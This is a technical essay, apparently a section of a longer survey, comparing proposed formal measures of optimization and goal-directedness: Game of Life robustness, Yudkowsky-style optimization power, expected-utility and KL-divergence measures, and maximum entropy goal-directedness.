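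Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that updates in steps by fixed rules. It is a good place to test Flint's ideas because it has no built-in boundary between agents and their surroundings, and its whole state can be inspected. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, 2021) considers a pattern of live cells and calls the rest of the board its context. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if placing it in any of them eventually leads to a board with that property. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

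Their clearest positive case is an eater, a pattern that destroys gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the board. If the board contains only an eater and gliders heading toward it, the eater is eventually left alone. A block corresponds to the bottle cap because it stays in place. A glider corresponds to the satellite because it doesn't return to its path after a collision.

Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board in the Game of Life as an optimizing system, since it becomes empty again after someone adds a few cells that soon die. They withdrew this after noticing that every finite pattern would also qualify, because it recovers in the same way when such cells appear in the empty areas around it. A useful definition must therefore say which perturbations matter.

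They also did not specify how to measure size. They considered counting the boards in a target set, counting live cells, measuring the smallest rectangle that encloses those cells, and using Kolmogorov complexity, but found none clearly correct. The choice affects retargetability as well as robustness. For example, rotating a glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, can make it fire into a different quarter of the board. The rotation is a small change when measured by the length of its description, even though it alters many cells.

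They suggest that retargetability and robustness may conflict. A pattern that works as a computer is easy to retarget by changing its input, so it is not robust to anything on the board that changes that input. The robot in the valley has the same weakness, since a tiny change in its memory can give it a new goal.

### Dovetail and the search for a formal definition

Dovetail, a research group that Altair leads, continues this work with dynamical systems. The group's wiki page *Defining optimization* states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Its difficult cases include the bottle cap and ergodic systems, whose states eventually spread out over the whole space, so optimization in them can only be temporary. Flint had suggested dealing with the eventual decay of every closed system by setting a time limit or assuming an outside power source.

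Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers, even ones as simple as a valley, but finds agents more interesting. The reviewer who found Flint's perturbation condition redundant thought the class of optimizers was too broad to be a good starting point for studying AI risk, because it also includes pandemics and runaway global warming. According to the reviewer, an agent also learns, so it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. That ability raises an agent's universal intelligence score, but Flint's definition doesn't require it.

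The wiki's page *Optimization* describes an optimizing system as one whose state moves up a given ordering, which brings back the ranking that Flint had left out. It adds that measuring this movement in bits requires a probability measure over the states. When one can attribute the optimization to a particular region of the system, robustness and retargetability are further measures of its strength. The page uses "optimization power" to mean optimization per unit of time, which differs from Yudkowsky's usage. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to take such statements as the group's opinion, because the field agrees on very little.

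In early 2025, Altair reported in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the group's fellows had written several explanatory posts and two with small original results, but no papers. In February 2026, Cifuentes, one of the later fellows, proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that any sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent contains enough knowledge of its environment for someone to reconstruct that environment approximately by querying the agent. An earlier version of the theorem covered only agents that never act randomly and that observe their whole environment. The theorem doesn't define optimization or measure its strength. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists as an open question how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an optimizer, which is close to what Filan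 wanted from a definition in 2018.

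## The 2023 proposals: comparing an action with a default distribution

Claude Shannon's theory of communication turned the vague idea of information into a quantity, in bits, that applies in any setting. In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would do the same for optimization. Their first post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May), reviews earlier attempts. The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (August), lists formal requirements and proves that they leave little room for new measures. Altair commented on the first post, and both posts discuss his work, but he is not an author of either.

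### Scoring an action

Flint's definition has no separate agent. The 2023 posts bring the agent back and have it choose an action a. The action distribution pₐ gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action, and p is the default distribution. An outcome's score is its OP, with p as the base measure. An action's score, its expected OP, is the average over its possible outcomes:

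OP(a) = −Σₓ pₐ(x) log₂ p{y : y ≽ x}

Suppose a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy if nobody puts a robot in it. A robot that always tidies the room scores 11 bits. One that succeeds half the time scores 5.5 bits, because an untidy room is the worst outcome and scores zero.

Only the worst outcome scores zero, so an action that changes nothing usually scores above zero, as a random pick among Armstrong's eight states did. Expected OP can even favour an action that lowers expected utility over one that raises it. The sequel gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, so the default expected utility is about 2.33. Guaranteeing the middle outcome raises expected utility to 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best or the worst outcome lowers expected utility to 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

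Altair doubts that a measure of optimization needs utilities. In the comments on the first post, he argued that optimization is only movement up an ordering, and that utilities matter to agents because agents must choose between gambles. Natural selection never makes such a choice. This is a good defence of OP for definite outcomes, but it doesn't help expected OP. Averaging over uncertain outcomes requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, and expected OP uses the bits as if they were utilities.

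### Three attempts to use utilities

Altair had himself tried to use utilities in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and so earn ever better returns. He therefore divided the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value:

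OP = (dE[u]/dt) / |E[u]|

The result depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. A rise in expected utility from 1 to 2 is an increase of 100%, but if we first add 100 to every utility, which changes no preferences, the same improvement is an increase of less than 1%. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which a process has no resources left to act with. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change, and thought exponential growth should require growing optimization power.

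MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility from the worst outcome, whose utility is u_min. Their formula gives the share of default expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ_{y ≽ x} p(y)(u(y) − u_min) / Σ_y p(y)(u(y) − u_min) ]

Adding a constant to the utilities or rescaling them doesn't change the score. But the authors reject the formula because, they write, adding an impossible outcome with an enormous negative utility could make the score arbitrarily low. In fact, this raises the score. As u_min falls, the other outcomes become almost equally far above it, so the share approaches the default probability of doing at least as well, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's OP from below. For example, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with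 a utility of −1,000 raises that to 1.58 bits, almost exactly its OP.

They were right to reject the formula, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all. The formula was also meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best, and it doesn't. The second best always scores zero, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total and the other two contribute all of it.

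The third attempt, a result from John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), treats optimizing as shortening the world's description in a particular code. If the code uses short strings for worlds that contain a finished house and long strings for worlds that contain piles of lumber, building the house shortens the description. Any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes gives such a code. The code assigns each outcome x a string of −log₂ q(x) bits, where q is a probability distribution with q(x) proportional to 2^u(x). The expected length of the description is a constant minus expected utility.

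Each bit saved is therefore one unit of expected utility, and doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. This arbitrary scale doesn't matter for Wentworth's purpose, which was to reinterpret utility maximizers as agents that try to make the world resemble a particular model. But as a measure of optimization, the number of bits saved provides no information beyond expected utility.

### Why the requirements lead back to expected utility

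*Optimisation Measures* lists six formal requirements. The score should be continuous, so that tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make it jump. It should stay the same if we multiply all utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. It should also be convex-linear, meaning that a random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird.

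The authors proved that any measure meeting the first six is just expected utility with a different zero and unit. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is the average of scores given to individual outcomes. Since actions with higher expected utility must score higher, those outcome scores rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank every gamble the same way can differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. The requirement of zero for unchanged expected utility then fixes the constant:

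OP(a) = (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p) / scale

The scale can depend on the default distribution and the utilities, but not on the action. The proof needs a small repair to exclude utility functions that rate all outcomes equally. Otherwise, shrinking all the utilities toward zero would have to leave the score unchanged, because only their scale changes, but continuity would force the score to zero.

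One possible scale is the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. On this scale, the robot that always tidies the room scores 0.9995, and it would score almost the same if a tidy room were a million times rarer by default. The scale also has the flaw that the authors attributed to their worst-outcome formula, since an impossible but terrible outcome widens the gap and pushes every score toward zero. A commenter on the first post suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution instead. This ignores impossible outcomes and gives the robot a score of about 45, or about 23 if it succeeds half the time. The authors concede that a clever choice of scale might still produce something useful.

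### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on embedded agency had inspired Flint, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would produce a result at least as good. The sequel measures disturbance by KL divergence, which tells how far, in bits, one probability distribution lies from another:

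OP(a) = min D(p′ ‖ p), over all p′ with at least the expected utility of pₐ

The order of the two distributions affects the scores. The sequel prints D(p ‖ p′), with the default first. In that order, the robot that always tidies the room scores infinity, because it rules out an outcome that the default makes almost certain, and the robot that succeeds half the time scores only 0.99 bits. With the default second, as in the formula above, they score 11 and about 4.5 bits. The second robot's score is lower than its expected OP of 5.5 because KL divergence subtracts the one bit of uncertainty about whether it succeeds.

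The default-second order gives the robots more sensible scores, but it has drawbacks. If an action guarantees the best outcome and another outcome improves until it ties for best, the score suddenly drops, so the measure is no longer continuous. Harmful actions are also a problem. The sequel scores a harmful action as minus the size of the smallest disturbance that would make things as good as the default again. A faulty robot that makes sure the room stays untidy has removed only a 1 in 2,048 chance of tidiness, but it scores minus infinity with the distributions swapped, compared with less than a thousandth of a bit below zero in the printed order.

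The table shows how the four proposals fare against the six requirements, with Garrabrant's in the printed order.

| Requirement | Expected OP | Worst-outcome formula | Altair's ratio | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | No | No | Except where expected utility is zero | Yes, by the sequel's proof |
| Unaffected by rescaling utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by adding a constant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
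| Zero if expected utility is unchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher for higher expected utility | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mixtures score the average | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Taking the minimum removes credit for wasted effort. Suppose the tidying robot also always leaves the light on, and the light would otherwise be on half the time. The result lies 12 bits from the default, but the robot scores only 11, because a tidy room with the light left to chance is just as good. The measure also depends on how much utility improves. In the three-outcome example, guaranteeing the middle outcome scores about 0.12 bits when the default is the second argument of the divergence. If that outcome's utility drops from 3 to 1, it falls below the default's average utility, and guaranteeing it counts as harm.

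The distribution that achieves the minimum weights each outcome's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, which shifts probability toward better outcomes. The "Boltzmann optimizer" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* makes the same kind of shift. In the paper's four-state example, an optimizing power of 1 makes the two best states more likely, while a power of 10 favours only the best. Doubling the utilities would halve the power needed for a given shift but would not change Garrabrant's score.

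A commenter on the sequel questioned why higher expected utility should mean more optimization. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the robbery seems to take more optimization power. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. If the robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it, the difficulty of the robbery is not very impressive. Garrabrant's measure gives the same result, because it counts any difficulty beyond what the income required as wasted effort. Yudkowsky's does too when the outcomes are certain, since he never meant OP to measure effort.

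### Where the default comes from

All these measures except Wentworth's and Altair's take a default distribution as given. Garrett Baker objected in the comments on the first post that this makes optimization depend on what the observer knows. He argued that the better someone understands an agent, the less its success surprises them, so to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. A reply used the tidy-room example, where the robot's 11 bits reflect beliefs about the room without the robot. An observer who grows more confident that the room would have stayed untidy gives the robot a higher score. Instead of imagining the room without the robot, someone could run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once.

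This answers Baker's objection for robots and rooms. But an experimenter would need thousands of trials to estimate a 1 in 2,048 chance, and about twice as many for each additional bit, so no experiment could confirm a score of several hundred bits. There is no obvious way to run the experiment for natural selection. Altair had raised this problem in 2012, asking whether "in the absence of" an optimizer means that its matter is gone or that it is there but does nothing. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. Altair replied that noise is often worse than nothing, since a car with random controls swerves into things while a car with no driver stays where it is.

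Another commenter thought that finding the default was almost the whole problem. It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution can reflect this by making tacos less likely in the desert. But to construct that distribution, one would need to know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure. A third commenter replied that the choice of a default is unavoidable, and that any measure said to work without one has a hidden default. If we list the laws of physics continuing to hold as one outcome and add a vast number of outcomes in which they break, counting outcomes would give a huge score to anything that prefers the laws intact.

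Abram Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) shows how artificial the default can be. Yudkowsky had described a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he could predict none of the turns but could predict that they would arrive. Scoring the friend against random turns at every intersection would misrepresent Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he expects the friend to reach the airport whichever way the first turn goes. The default has to remove what Yudkowsky knows about the friend's purpose but keep everything else he knows about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need to detect agents first, which would make the measure a check on agents already identified rather than a way to find them. Armstrong's coarse-graining wouldn't solve this problem, because it specifies which worlds to treat as the same, not which beliefs to remove.

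### Choosing at random as the default

MacDermott's later work uses a default that is much easier to specify. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it picks every available action with equal probability.

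The calculation starts with a model of how an agent with that goal would behave. Since an agent can pursue a goal without being good at it, the method considers every level of expected utility the agent could achieve and finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. This yields a family of policies that runs from the worst possible play, through pure chance, to perfect play. MEG takes the policy π* that best predicts the system's actual decisions and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess. For a single decision among n actions:

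MEG = E[log π*(action)] − log(1/n)

In the paper's example, a mouse can smell whether cheese lies to its left or right. It scores 1 bit if it always goes toward the cheese and 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time. For a single decision where the mouse does better than chance, the calculation is the same as Garrabrant's measure with the default distribution second, but applied to actions instead of outcomes and with a uniform default. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the goal. The authors note that one could give such behaviour a negative sign.

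MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success then gave less evidence that the agent was trying. When they let the method search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming only for those.

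The uniform default brings back the problem of the outcome space, because the score now depends on how many actions are available. If the mouse had four paths and only one led to the cheese, always taking the right one would score 2 bits instead of 1. The choice of variables used to define the goal matters even more. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the MEG paper advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text. It presents MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness in a chosen set of variables, and a low score may only mean that someone chose the wrong ones.

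Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure is possible. They imagine a mouse near a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it moves, so wanting to reach the black hole looks the same as wandering at random. If every move leads to the same utility, MEG is zero, which seems right for a measure of evidence. OP would be zero too. Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer, because the same behaviour may fit wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food. They also argue that the calculation becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another.

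Later work on language models makes other comparisons. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt (a co-author of the MEG paper) and others that estimates an agent's capabilities, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the agent's environment to see whether its goal-directed behaviour persists, a test much like the one Flint's definition would suggest. It also examines the model's internal representations.
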